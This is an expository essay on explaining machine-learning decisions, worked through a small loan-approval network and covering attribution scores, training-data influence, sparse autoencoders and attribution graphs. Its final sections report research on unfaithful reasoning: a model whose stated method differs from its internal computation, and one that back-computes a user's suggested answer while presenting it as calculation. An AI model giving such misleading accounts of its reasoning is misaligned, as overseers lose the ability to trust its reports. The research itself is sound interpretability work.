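Any rule that uses the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with debt near the applicant has two worst-case success rates, one for recognising a rising model and one for recognising a falling model. These rates can't add up to more than 1, which is the total that tossing a coin achieves.

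The proof generalises the table. The scores must add up to the overall change in the model's output between the baseline and the applicant, but this doesn't constrain how the model behaves near the applicant. We can therefore choose any behaviour there and change the model elsewhere to give the feature any score. This lets us build two models with identical scores, one rising near the applicant and the other falling, and a rule that uses only the scores must give the same verdict on both.

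A worst case may be rare, and model B would be an odd thing for a lender's training data to produce. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tables of data, including credit applications, and three collections of images. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to coin-tossing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, though not on the images. (The image tests concerned single pixels, which few people would ask about.)

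They advise defining the task and then querying the model directly. To find out what a little less debt would do, the lender can enter 0.35 instead of 0.4 and see the output rise from -0.9 to -0.7. More general questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would usually be enough to detect whether a model responds to any of ten features, given a limit on how steeply its output can change. A feature score still correctly describes how the applicant differs from the baseline, but it isn't advice on what to change.

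### Rankings that change with retraining

A single method, applied correctly, can give different reasons for models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that, across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed in at least one of their top three features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some instability of this kind is unavoidable when features are collinear (strongly correlated).

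Their theorem concerns rankings of features across a whole dataset, for instance by average absolute SHAP value. A ranking is faithful if it matches the scores in the model at hand, stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it decides every pair of features. (This is a different sense of "complete" from that of Sundararajan and colleagues.) The argument takes four lines:

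1. Since incomes before and after tax are nearly interchangeable, one training run can produce a model that relies more on the former, and another run a model that relies more on the latter.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say income before tax.
3. A stable ranking must then put it higher for both models.
4. For the model that relies more on income after tax, that ranking is unfaithful.

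The argument depends on the order of the two features being unstable, which correlation alone does not guarantee. The features must also be about equally useful, and training must involve some randomness. In Lending Club data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age mattered much more.

Caraker and colleagues tested how common this is by training 20 models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets, using XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees. They called a dataset unstable if at least one correlated pair of features appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 93% among datasets with 20 or more features, partly because they have more pairs that could be unstable. In a comparison on breast cancer data, 87% of feature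 pairs were unstable for networks and 37% for trees. Only a small part of that came from sampling noise in KernelSHAP.

In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with several correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of the refused applicants had a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender consulted. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many models and reporting near-equal features as tied. That suits a researcher who wants to know which features predict default in general. But one particular model refused the applicant, and if it relied on salary while another would have relied on bonuses, the average of their scores describes neither model. For a single decision, it seems better to report the less stable scores of the model that made it and acknowledge that retraining might have produced another reason.

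### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong somewhere?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has a more general objection. Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, partly because a post-hoc explanation cannot be entirely faithful. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that is meant to reproduce the first.
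2. If it reproduced the first model everywhere, the lender could use it instead, and would then have an interpretable model.
3. People turn to post-hoc explanations only when they lack such a replacement.
4. So the explanation differs from the model for some inputs, and is wrong about them.
5. Recipients cannot tell whether their own case is among those, so they have little reason to trust the explanation.

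Lundberg and Lee describe every explanation as a second model, which fits LIME exactly. Shapley values also imply a small model, which starts from the baseline's output and adds the score of each feature that has the applicant's value. With R2 as the baseline, this model predicts 1.5 - 0.9 = 0.6 for someone with the applicant's income and R2's debt, but the network gives 0.45. However, a lender who reports scores of -0.9 and -1.5 isn't necessarily predicting anything about such a person, and the scores are exactly right as averages over the two orders. A gradient is also a true statement about the model rather than an approximation of it.

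The claim that a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary is more convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues come close to accepting this claim when they write that complete faithfulness is often impossible without describing the whole model. The loan network is an exception, because the short approval rule that follows from its 13 numbers reproduces all its decisions. This supports Rudin's recommendation, since the lender could replace the network with that rule. The lender would still need the network if it used the scores to set interest rates, because the rule gives only the decisions.

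An explanation can differ from the model by leaving something out and still be true. "Your debt exceeds your income" leaves out the surcharge, but it is true and enough to explain the refusal. The formula 0.9 + income - 4 × debt is exact wherever debt exceeds both income and 0.3. Rudin's conclusion therefore holds for simplified models presented as covering every input, but not for explanations given with the range of inputs they apply to. In a large network, however, the region where such a formula is exact could be too small to matter.

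The lender can partly answer the last step, that recipients cannot tell whether the explanation fails in their own case, by running both models on the applicant and checking that they agree. However, Rudin also pointed out that two models can give the same output while relying on different features. If the lender used its logistic model to explain the network, both would output -0.9 and the check would pass. The stated contributions would be -0.3 and -0.6 instead of -0.2 and -0.7, and comparing the outputs for this applicant could not reveal the error. This is a harder problem for post-hoc explanation than an occasional visible mismatch.

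### False models that explain

Will Fleisher has answered Rudin by arguing that a simplified model can explain a network even if it is false in some respects. He compares such models to what philosophers call idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods used in explanations. For example, physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. This is false of every real gas, but the model still seems to explain something.

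Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare simplified models of AI systems with scientific models, but draw a more cautious conclusion. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for much everyday engineering, but GPS needs corrections from general relativity. Engineers know this and choose their models accordingly. A simplified model of a network can explain it reliably only if the people given the model also know where it works, where it fails and where it hasn't been tested. In 2019 Mittelstadt and colleagues found that research on explainable AI generally avoided working this out.

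Strevens's account of explanation suggests why some falsehoods are harmless. The forces between molecules make almost no difference to the pressure of a thin gas, so ignoring them does not misrepresent what the pressure depends on. By the same standard, the lender may ignore the surcharge when explaining the applicant's refusal, but not when explaining the refusal of a new applicant with R3's figures, whom the network refuses only because of the surcharge. The lender therefore has to check whether an idealisation is acceptable for each decision it explains.

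How much simplification is acceptable also depends on the reader. Schuster and Boge cite Anders Søgaard's proposal to choose the explanation with the lowest weighted sum of its size and its discrepancy from the model. They argue that someone debugging a model needs a more faithful explanation than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction. But the user is also less likely to notice an error. Physics students learn that the ideal gas is an idealisation, but a loan applicant who receives two numbers in a letter will probably take them literally unless the letter says otherwise.

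False simplifications are also harder to justify here than in physics. Nobody can follow every molecule of a gas, but the lender can answer any single what-if question exactly by running its network again. Simplification is easier to defend in an overview of how a large network treats thousands of customers, where there would be too many exact answers to read, but in a letter to one applicant it can do real harm. For example, a lender that treated the rate of -4 for debt as constant would promise the applicant approval for a cut in debt that would lead to another refusal.

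## Training examples as explanations of deep networks

A lender that uses the deep network could also show the applicant some old files, as the nearest-neighbour lender does. In the nearest-neighbour classifier, D2, D3 and D1 cast the votes that refuse the loan. The network, however, does not use the files after training, so the lender could delete all eight without changing any decision.

A training example cited for a decision can be related to it in several ways:

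- It resembles the new case, by some measure of similarity.
- It influenced the trained weights, so that without it the model would have scored the new case differently.
- It enters the calculation of the output.

A nearest-neighbour classifier's decision can be explained by showing the training examples used to calculate it. Most methods for deep networks identify only examples that resemble the case or influenced the prediction, a difference that would be hidden by a letter saying "we refused you because of these borrowers".

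### Neighbours inside the network

The simplest way to find similar cases for a network is to compare embeddings instead of the original features. The applicant's embedding in the loan network is (0, 0.6, 0.1), and the old loans are at these distances from it:

| Old loan | Distance by income and debt | Distance by embedding |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 1.910 | 0.141 |
| D1 | 0.894 | 0.412 |
| D2 | 0.316 | 0.412 |
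| D3 | 0.632 | 0.721 |
| R3 | 1.803 | 0.985 |
| R1 | 1.265 | 1.170 |
| R2 | 1.140 | 1.170 |
| R4 | 1.414 | 1.170 |

The three nearest borrowers all defaulted, but D4 has moved from last place to first. Debt exceeds income by 0.5 for D4 and 0.6 for the applicant, and the network's second unit measures this difference. A loan officer comparing the two files would probably see no resemblance, because D4's income and debt are both far below the applicant's.

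A large network has an embedding at every layer. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, looked for the best layer by checking how often the nearest training image had the label that the network predicted. Agreement rose from 96.2% at the first layer to 99.8% at the last for handwritten digits, and from 32.8% to 88.1% for the CIFAR photographs, so they searched for neighbours in the last layer. But a network has largely separated the classes by then, so almost any neighbour will have the predicted label, and agreement is weak evidence that the particular images shown explain much about the decision.

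Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane developed a more careful version, the twin system, which pairs a network with a nearest-neighbour model built on the same data. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) restricts the term to systems in which the network makes the prediction and the nearest-neighbour model only explains it. According to *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021), Kenny and Keane compare each unit's contribution, which is its value multiplied by its weight towards the predicted class, rather than raw embeddings. In one example, a network misread a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the twin retrieved a training image of a 1 that looked much like the 6.

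The loan network shows why the multiplication helps. The network refuses a new applicant with R3's figures. By raw embedding, the nearest loan is R3, followed by R1, R2 and R4 at equal distances. All four repaid, so a twin with k = 3 would vote to approve. Multiplying the units by their output weights of 1.5, -1 and -3 gives more weight to differences in the surcharge on debt. The three nearest loans are then R3, D3 and D2, so the twin votes 2 to 1 to refuse, matching the network's decision.

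*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* treats this closer match as evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. The match is some evidence of this, but Rudin's warning applies here too, since two models can give the same output for different reasons.

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, link parts of an image to parts of its neighbours. When a network misclassified a leopard as a cheetah, their method matched each of three regions of the photograph with a region in a training image of a cheetah. They describe the matched regions as the places where the network learned these features. This is a claim that the training images influenced the network, but the method finds the regions by looking for resemblance among the 50 nearest neighbours.

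They tested whether such regions matter by covering the highlighted regions in a set of bird training photographs and training the network further. Its accuracy fell to 45.9%, compared with 61.6% when they covered random regions. The highlighted regions therefore matter together, but the test does not show that one patch of one cheetah led to the mistake about the leopard.

### Influence on the weights

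To measure influence directly, one could retrain the model without an example and see what changes. This is far too slow to repeat for every example, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an estimate from statistics:

change in loss on the new case ≈ (1/n) × g(new)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. There are n training examples, and z is the one to remove. For any case, g is the gradient of its loss with respect to the model's weights. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to those weights.

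The formula works from right to left. The gradient g(z) measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights, and in which direction. H⁻¹ converts this into how far the weights would move if the example were removed, given how strongly the other examples constrain them. g(new) then converts this movement into a change in the loss on the new case. Examples that the model fits badly pull harder on the weights, so outliers tend to have more influence.

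The estimate works well for logistic regression. Take the version of the lender's model with coefficients of 1.31 and -0.59, which came from training with a penalty and gives the applicant log-odds of -0.50. With the log-odds in place of the loss, and the model's constant still fixed at zero, the results are:

| Loan removed | Estimated change in the applicant's log-odds | Change after retraining |
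|---|---|---|
| D3 or R4 | +0.086 | +0.097 |
| D2 or R2 | +0.052 | +0.055 |
| D1 or R1 | +0.029 | +0.031 |
| D4 or R3 | -0.008 | -0.010 |

D2 is the closest loan by income and debt, but D3 has more influence. R4 was repaid, yet it lowered the applicant's score as much as D3 did, because a borrower with little debt who repays and a borrower with a lot of debt who defaults are both evidence that higher debt goes with default. Koh and Liang similarly found that, in a network that distinguished dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it to recognise a fish were of dogs. Such examples are puzzling as explanations, even when the influence values are accurate, because an applicant is unlikely to accept another customer's repayment as a reason for refusal.

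Developers have more use for training examples as explanations. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They deliberately left only four young children in the data, three of whom had returned, and the model then misjudged many other children. The coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

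### What the estimate means for a network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique best set of weights. With a suitable penalty, logistic regression has one, but networks usually have many sets of weights that fit about equally well, and engineers often stop training early. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes for a small network with 2,616 weights, although they retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch. Later researchers found much poorer matches, and some called the estimates "fragile".

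In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues found that most of the mismatch arises because the formula estimates a different quantity, not because it is inaccurate. For a network, it estimates fairly accurately what would happen if one removed an example's contribution to the training loss while keeping the weights and the other predictions close to their present values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation when it applied the technique to large language models. But an applicant who asks about D3's influence probably wants to know what the lender would have decided if it had never had D3's file.

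That question is difficult in its own right because training typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so retraining a network on the same data can give a different result. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that this randomness almost completely hides the effect of removing one example, which becomes visible only in an average over many training runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines influence as an average over training randomness. *LoRIF* (2026) measured such averages by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, 2,550 times. The scores from one recent method, LoGRA, had a correlation of only 0.36 with the measured effects.

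*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the averaging by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the examples. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each example's weight in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by removing a random 1% of the CIFAR training images and retraining. The predicted losses correlated with the actual ones at 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions become less accurate when more data is removed, and the training procedure must be smooth enough for small changes to have regular effects.

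As with feature scores, someone refused a loan needs an answer about the particular model used in the decision, and this method gives one. Explaining each prediction takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the compute needed for large batches by measuring combinations of predictions and estimating the individual ones from them.

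Even exact calculation does not settle which examples mattered most. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, for which they could calculate influence accurately. They ranked the examples by the effect of one extra training step, then by the effect of fully re-optimising the model after a tiny change in an example's weight. The two rankings were almost unrelated. The order also changed when they measured the model's raw score instead of its loss.

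Li and colleagues show that similarity is also a kind of influence. Suppose we freeze a network's embedding and take a single training step that raises the output for an old case, whatever its outcome was. The output for the new case then rises in proportion to the inner product of the two embeddings, a common measure of similarity. A list of similar cases therefore shows influence exactly, but only for this training step, which ignores whether the borrower repaid and is not used in practice.

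Influential examples may not contain what the model appears to have learned from them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They took cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right and checked whether influence scores identified the sentences. For one pattern, involving phrases such as "there are few", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences showed the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time.

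Facts did little better, at no more than 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Some of these sentences may have helped the model, since it can learn which answers are common without learning the fact. But a reader who expects a source for the fact will often get a sentence that does not state it.

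### Removing the cited examples

Yadav and Chaudhuri compared neighbours with influence functions by removing the examples that each method cited and retraining. If the examples matter, their removal should change the prediction. These are the percentages of test images whose predicted label changed:

| Images and method | 1 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed | 15 removed | 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
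| Digits, neighbours | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Digits, influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR, neighbours | 21.2 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR, influence | 23 | 19 | 22 | 19 | 21 |

The two methods look about equally good, but the results do not show that either explains predictions well. Removing 20 examples changed no more predictions than removing one. In the CIFAR tests with neighbours, the loss fell for about 70% of the images, so most predictions improved after the researchers removed the examples meant to explain them. Much of the change probably came from retraining. Removing random images as a control would have shown how much, but the paper reports no such test.

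The comparison was also unfair to influence functions. To save time, Yadav and Chaudhuri looked for influential examples among only 1,000 training images, but searched the whole training set for neighbours. They suggest this as one reason for the similar results, and also suggest that the remaining images contain enough information to replace the removed ones. If so, no short list of examples can make much difference to a typical prediction, just as removing any one of the eight loans leaves the applicant's log-odds below zero.

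### Networks that decide by cases

Some networks avoid the problem by using examples in the decision itself. A prototype network for images, such as ProtoPNet from 2019, learns a set of prototypes and ties each one to a patch of a training image. It compares every part of a new image with every prototype, keeps the best match for each, and calculates a score for each class:

score = sum over prototypes of (weight of the prototype × similarity of its best match)

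If the network classifies a bird as a sparrow because part of its wing resembles a patch from a training photograph, that similarity is a term in the sum. The other training images affect the decision only through the weights. Kenny and colleagues note that such networks are often less accurate and depend on a particular design, so they preferred to explain existing networks after training.

KernelICL, the method that Miftachov and colleagues used for their diabetes predictions, keeps every training example in the calculation. It starts from TabICL, a network trained in advance on synthetic tables, which reads a whole table of past cases together with a new case and predicts the outcome in one pass. KernelICL replaces the last stage with a weighted average:

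prediction = sum of w_i × y_i, where w_i = K(x, x_i) / sum over j of K(x, x_j)

Here y_i is 1 if borrower i repaid and 0 otherwise, and K, the kernel, measures how similar the new case x is to the old case x_i. Miftachov and colleagues place such methods on a scale of four levels:

- **Level 0, opaque:** any function of the data may produce the prediction.
- **Level 1, mechanistic:** the prediction is a weighted average of training labels.
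- **Level 2, geometric:** the network also embeds new and old cases in the same way, so that identical cases get identical embeddings.
- **Level 3, distance-based:** the weight also depends only on the distance between the embeddings and falls as the distance grows.

TabICL processes old and new cases differently, so KernelICL reaches level 2 by running the old cases through part of the network a second time, as if they were new. A common level 3 kernel is K = e^(-γ × distance²), where γ sets how fast the weights fall with distance. Ordinary nearest neighbours is also at level 3, since it gives equal weight to the k closest cases and zero to the rest.

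A weighted average over thousands of cases would be useless to a reader, so Miftachov and colleagues measure how many cases carry the weight. Their measure is perplexity, e^(-sum of w_i × ln w_i). If five cases share the weight equally, the perplexity is 5. Applying the same kernel to the loan network's embedding gives:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of D4 | 22% | 49% |
| Weight of D1 and of D2 | 19% each | 23% each |
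| Weight of D3 | 14% | 4% |
| Weight of the four repaid loans together | 26% | 0.6% |
| Probability of repayment | 0.26 | 0.006 |
| Perplexity | 7.0 | 3.3 |

A larger γ leaves fewer files to read but also changes the prediction. If the lender decided by the longer list and showed the applicant a shorter one, the shorter list would be another post-hoc explanation, so the lender must use the same list for both.

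On 55 datasets with between 645 and 109,099 cases, KernelICL averaged 82.87% accuracy with this kernel. The original TabICL averaged 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged many runs, and the differences in rank were not statistically significant. However, KernelICL's average perplexity was 28.6% of the training cases, which for a lender with 10,000 past loans is like giving equal weight to about 2,900 of them. The nearest-neighbour version had similar accuracy and spread its weight over fewer cases. At comparable perplexity, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than nearest neighbours in the original features.

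### Visible weights and hidden similarity

One objection to KernelICL is that it only moves the opaque part. Anyone can check the weighted average, but the weights come from an embedding of 512 numbers that nobody can read. Miftachov and colleagues acknowledge that a simple kernel "concentrates representational complexity in the embedding function". The applicant would learn that D4 counted most, but not why a borrower with such different figures counted at all. In the loan network, the formula for the second unit shows why, but finding the reason in a large network would take another explanation method.

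No nearest-neighbour classifier's list of neighbours shows its distance formula, but the lender's formula has two scales, which the lender can state in a sentence. Miftachov and colleagues partly remedy this for learned similarity by measuring the features on which the neighbours agree. In the diabetes data, glucose ranked first, followed by body mass index and age, and doctors recognise all three as risk factors. This reassures a doctor about the model in general, but it is an average over many patients and does not explain why these five neighbours were chosen for this patient. They add that only clinical validation could show whether the pattern reflects causes.

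The weights also don't show all of an old loan's influence on the prediction. KernelICL calculates its embeddings from the whole table, including the recorded outcomes, so an old loan can affect the prediction by changing the weights of other loans, even if its own weight is close to zero. In an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed distance, a loan outside the nearest k has no effect.

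Even so, an applicant who can see the weights can dispute the evidence. Suppose D4 repaid but a clerk recorded a default. If the loan network's embedding stays fixed and γ = 1, correcting the record would add D4's 22% to the repaid side and raise the probability of repayment from 0.26 to 0.48, just short of approval. With KernelICL itself, the lender would have to rerun the model, because the corrected outcome would also change the embeddings.

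## Internal mechanisms and the model's own account

The numbers in a large network's embedding are hard to read partly because few of them stand for just one thing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for internal parts that each stand for one thing, and try to show how those parts produce the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. If a network writes text, people can also ask it for its reasons, which takes much less work.

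### Finding parts with a meaning

A network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units, which researchers call superposition. It works as long as few of the concepts occur together. Suppose two numbers in an embedding record three events from an applicant's past year:

| Event | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | 1 | 0 |
| Got divorced | -0.5 | 0.87 |
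| Moved house | -0.5 | -0.87 |

Each event has its own direction, although neither number stands for a single event. When events coincide, their numbers add up. Someone who went through all three would get (0, 0), the same as someone who went through none, but few people go through all three in one year.

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that tries to recover such directions. Researchers train it on the embeddings x that the original network produces for a great many inputs. It calculates a longer list, a, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

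a = max(0, W × x + b)

copy of x = V × a

Training sets W, b and V to minimise

(squared distance between x and its copy) + λ × (sum of the numbers in a)

The distance term preserves the information in x. The other term pushes most of the numbers in a to zero for any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example, each event could get its own number in a. Researchers call these numbers "features", but "internal features" is clearer because they are parts of a network rather than measured properties of a case, such as income. People label an internal feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the label is an interpretation.

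### Testing whether a part matters

An internal feature can be active during a decision without affecting it. To test whether it does, researchers switch the feature off, or replace its value with the one it takes on another input, and see whether the output changes.

The lender's network shows how this can go wrong. For the applicant, its three units have the values 0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the log-odds are -0.9. Switching off the second unit raises the log-odds to -0.3, and switching off only the third raises them to -0.6. The lender refuses the loan in both cases, so someone who tested one unit at a time and looked only at the decision would conclude that neither unit mattered. Switching off both raises the log-odds to zero, and the applicant gets the loan.

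Patching can mislead too. For R2, a borrower who repaid, the first unit has the value 1. Patching that value into the applicant's run gives 1.5 - 0.9 = 0.6, and so an approval. But the first two units are never both active for a real applicant, so the result is weak evidence of how the network classifies real applicants.

### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace how a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. The method replaces parts of the model's layers with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to reproduce what those parts do to their input. The result is a "replacement model" built from internal features. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts.

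To study a single prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that correct whatever the replacement model gets wrong. They also hold fixed the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each word receives from earlier ones. The corrected replacement matches the original output exactly by construction, but it may compute that output differently. The researchers draw its calculation as an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much internal features contribute to one another. These contributions add up, as they do in a linear model. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes.

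In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how internal features led to outputs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers grouped related features by hand and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to promote "Austin". They also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations were partly right.

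The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group weakened but the group that promotes capitals in general was largely unchanged, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" group with the "California" group from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

In another of their cases, which is closer to a real decision, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but internal features for it were active. The mention of pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. Suppressing these features changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits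 the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders also represented in the model.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs show what information moved between words but not why it moved. In a prompt about opposites, one crucial interaction worked by changing attention, and the graph missed it. The graphs also don't show why an internal feature stayed inactive, and nobody can interpret their error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

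### Does this amount to a causal explanation?

The Dallas graph does fairly well by Woodward's standard, since it correctly predicts what the model would have written if "California" had been active instead of "Texas". But the interventions are less clean than typing a different debt into a form. Suppressing a group means pushing it to a negative multiple of its normal value, and some replacements worked only at several times normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues take the strengths they needed as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Some predictions also failed. For instance, activating the internal features for unfamiliar names did not stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan.

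By the mechanistic standard, the graph is a sketch in Craver's sense. It shows components and the order in which they act, but leaves out the role of attention.

A list of active internal features, without a graph or interventions, explains much less. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such lists help to predict what a model would have done with a different prompt. In one case, a model misstated the range of a programming function's results in 26 of 30 attempts when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers gave another model the original conversation and asked whether a proposed edit like this one would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could also look up the active internal features from a sparse autoencoder. Two other tools, which describe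 a network's activations in words, did not help either. Descriptions from one of them usually covered both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The test excluded interventions, so it doesn't count against attribution graphs that researchers have checked with interventions.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

More than one mechanism may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units, so it was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every sub-network that connects inputs to output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. On average, the units in each of these 85 circuits could be consistently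 interpreted as logical operations, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 ways.

Finding more than one circuit for the same decision is not always a worrying conflict. In the lender's network, either the second or the third unit alone would refuse the applicant, and both contribute to the refusal in the full network. Running a circuit by itself shows that it can produce the decision, but not that it acts alone when the full network runs.

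Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units in the network that matched the steps of each. Units counted as a match only if changing them affected the output in the same way as the corresponding change to the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. So the interventions, which are supposed to reveal the network's mechanism, did not distinguish between the two algorithms.

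The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but they ask anyone who thinks so to show why the problem would disappear. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused has more reason to want one, because two incompatible accounts cannot both describe what happened.

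### Philosophical standards and the limits of complexity

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that some difficulties in interpreting a network's internal mechanisms come from unexamined assumptions. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one broad internal feature or several narrow ones. Researchers often treat this splitting as a defect because they expect a single true way to divide up a network. Biologists, by contrast, study organs, cells or molecules depending on the question. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

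They also want researchers to separate the part that carries information from what it represents, since "feature" can mean either. Some researchers claimed to have found a language model's "beliefs" because they could read from its activations whether a statement was true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that information counts as a belief only if it drives the system's behaviour, and later researchers added interventions to check this.

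This pluralism accounts for splitting better than it accounts for differences due to chance. Barez and colleagues list instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, meaning that retraining one from a different random start can produce different internal features. A change of purpose doesn't explain those differences.

Sceptics doubt that networks are simple enough to explain through their internal mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott have called mechanistic interpretability reductionist. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at every level and that the lowest has no special status. But a higher level helps only if a few components at that level account for most of the network's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt. For a patient with fatigue and swollen ankles, they could not tell from the attribution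 graph whether the model asked about chest pain because it was weighing two diagnoses against each other. Searching for mechanisms also takes a lot of work, and nobody can check every circuit in a large network.

The sceptics are probably right that a complete account of a large network would be too long to follow, like that of a linear model with 10,000 small contributions. The Dallas example shows that some individual outputs do have short explanations, although nobody can yet tell in advance which ones.

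### Reasons in the model's own words

A lender that used a language model to decide on loans could ask the model to explain a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59 and, when asked how, wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph showed one path estimating the sum at about 92 and another working out that it ended in 5. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, by imitating explanations in its training text, so its explanation may not match its method.

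A chain of thought, which a model writes before answering, can cause the answer because each new word depends on the words already written, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. But a chain of thought may still misrepresent where the answer came from. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, though it cannot calculate that cosine directly. The user suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

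Researchers plant hints to measure how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available models that write long chains of thought. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with various hints towards a wrong answer. If the answer changed to the hinted one, Young treated the hint as the cause. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought presented the answer as depending on the hint.

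It did so for 69.7% of 10,276 changed answers, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An Anthropic team led by Yanda Chen had reported much lower figures in 2025: 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps partly because the new hints were more explicit. The method of judging also matters a great deal, as a comparison with a keyword search (backed up by three other models in unclear cases) shows:

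| Hint in favour of the wrong answer | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question mark it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

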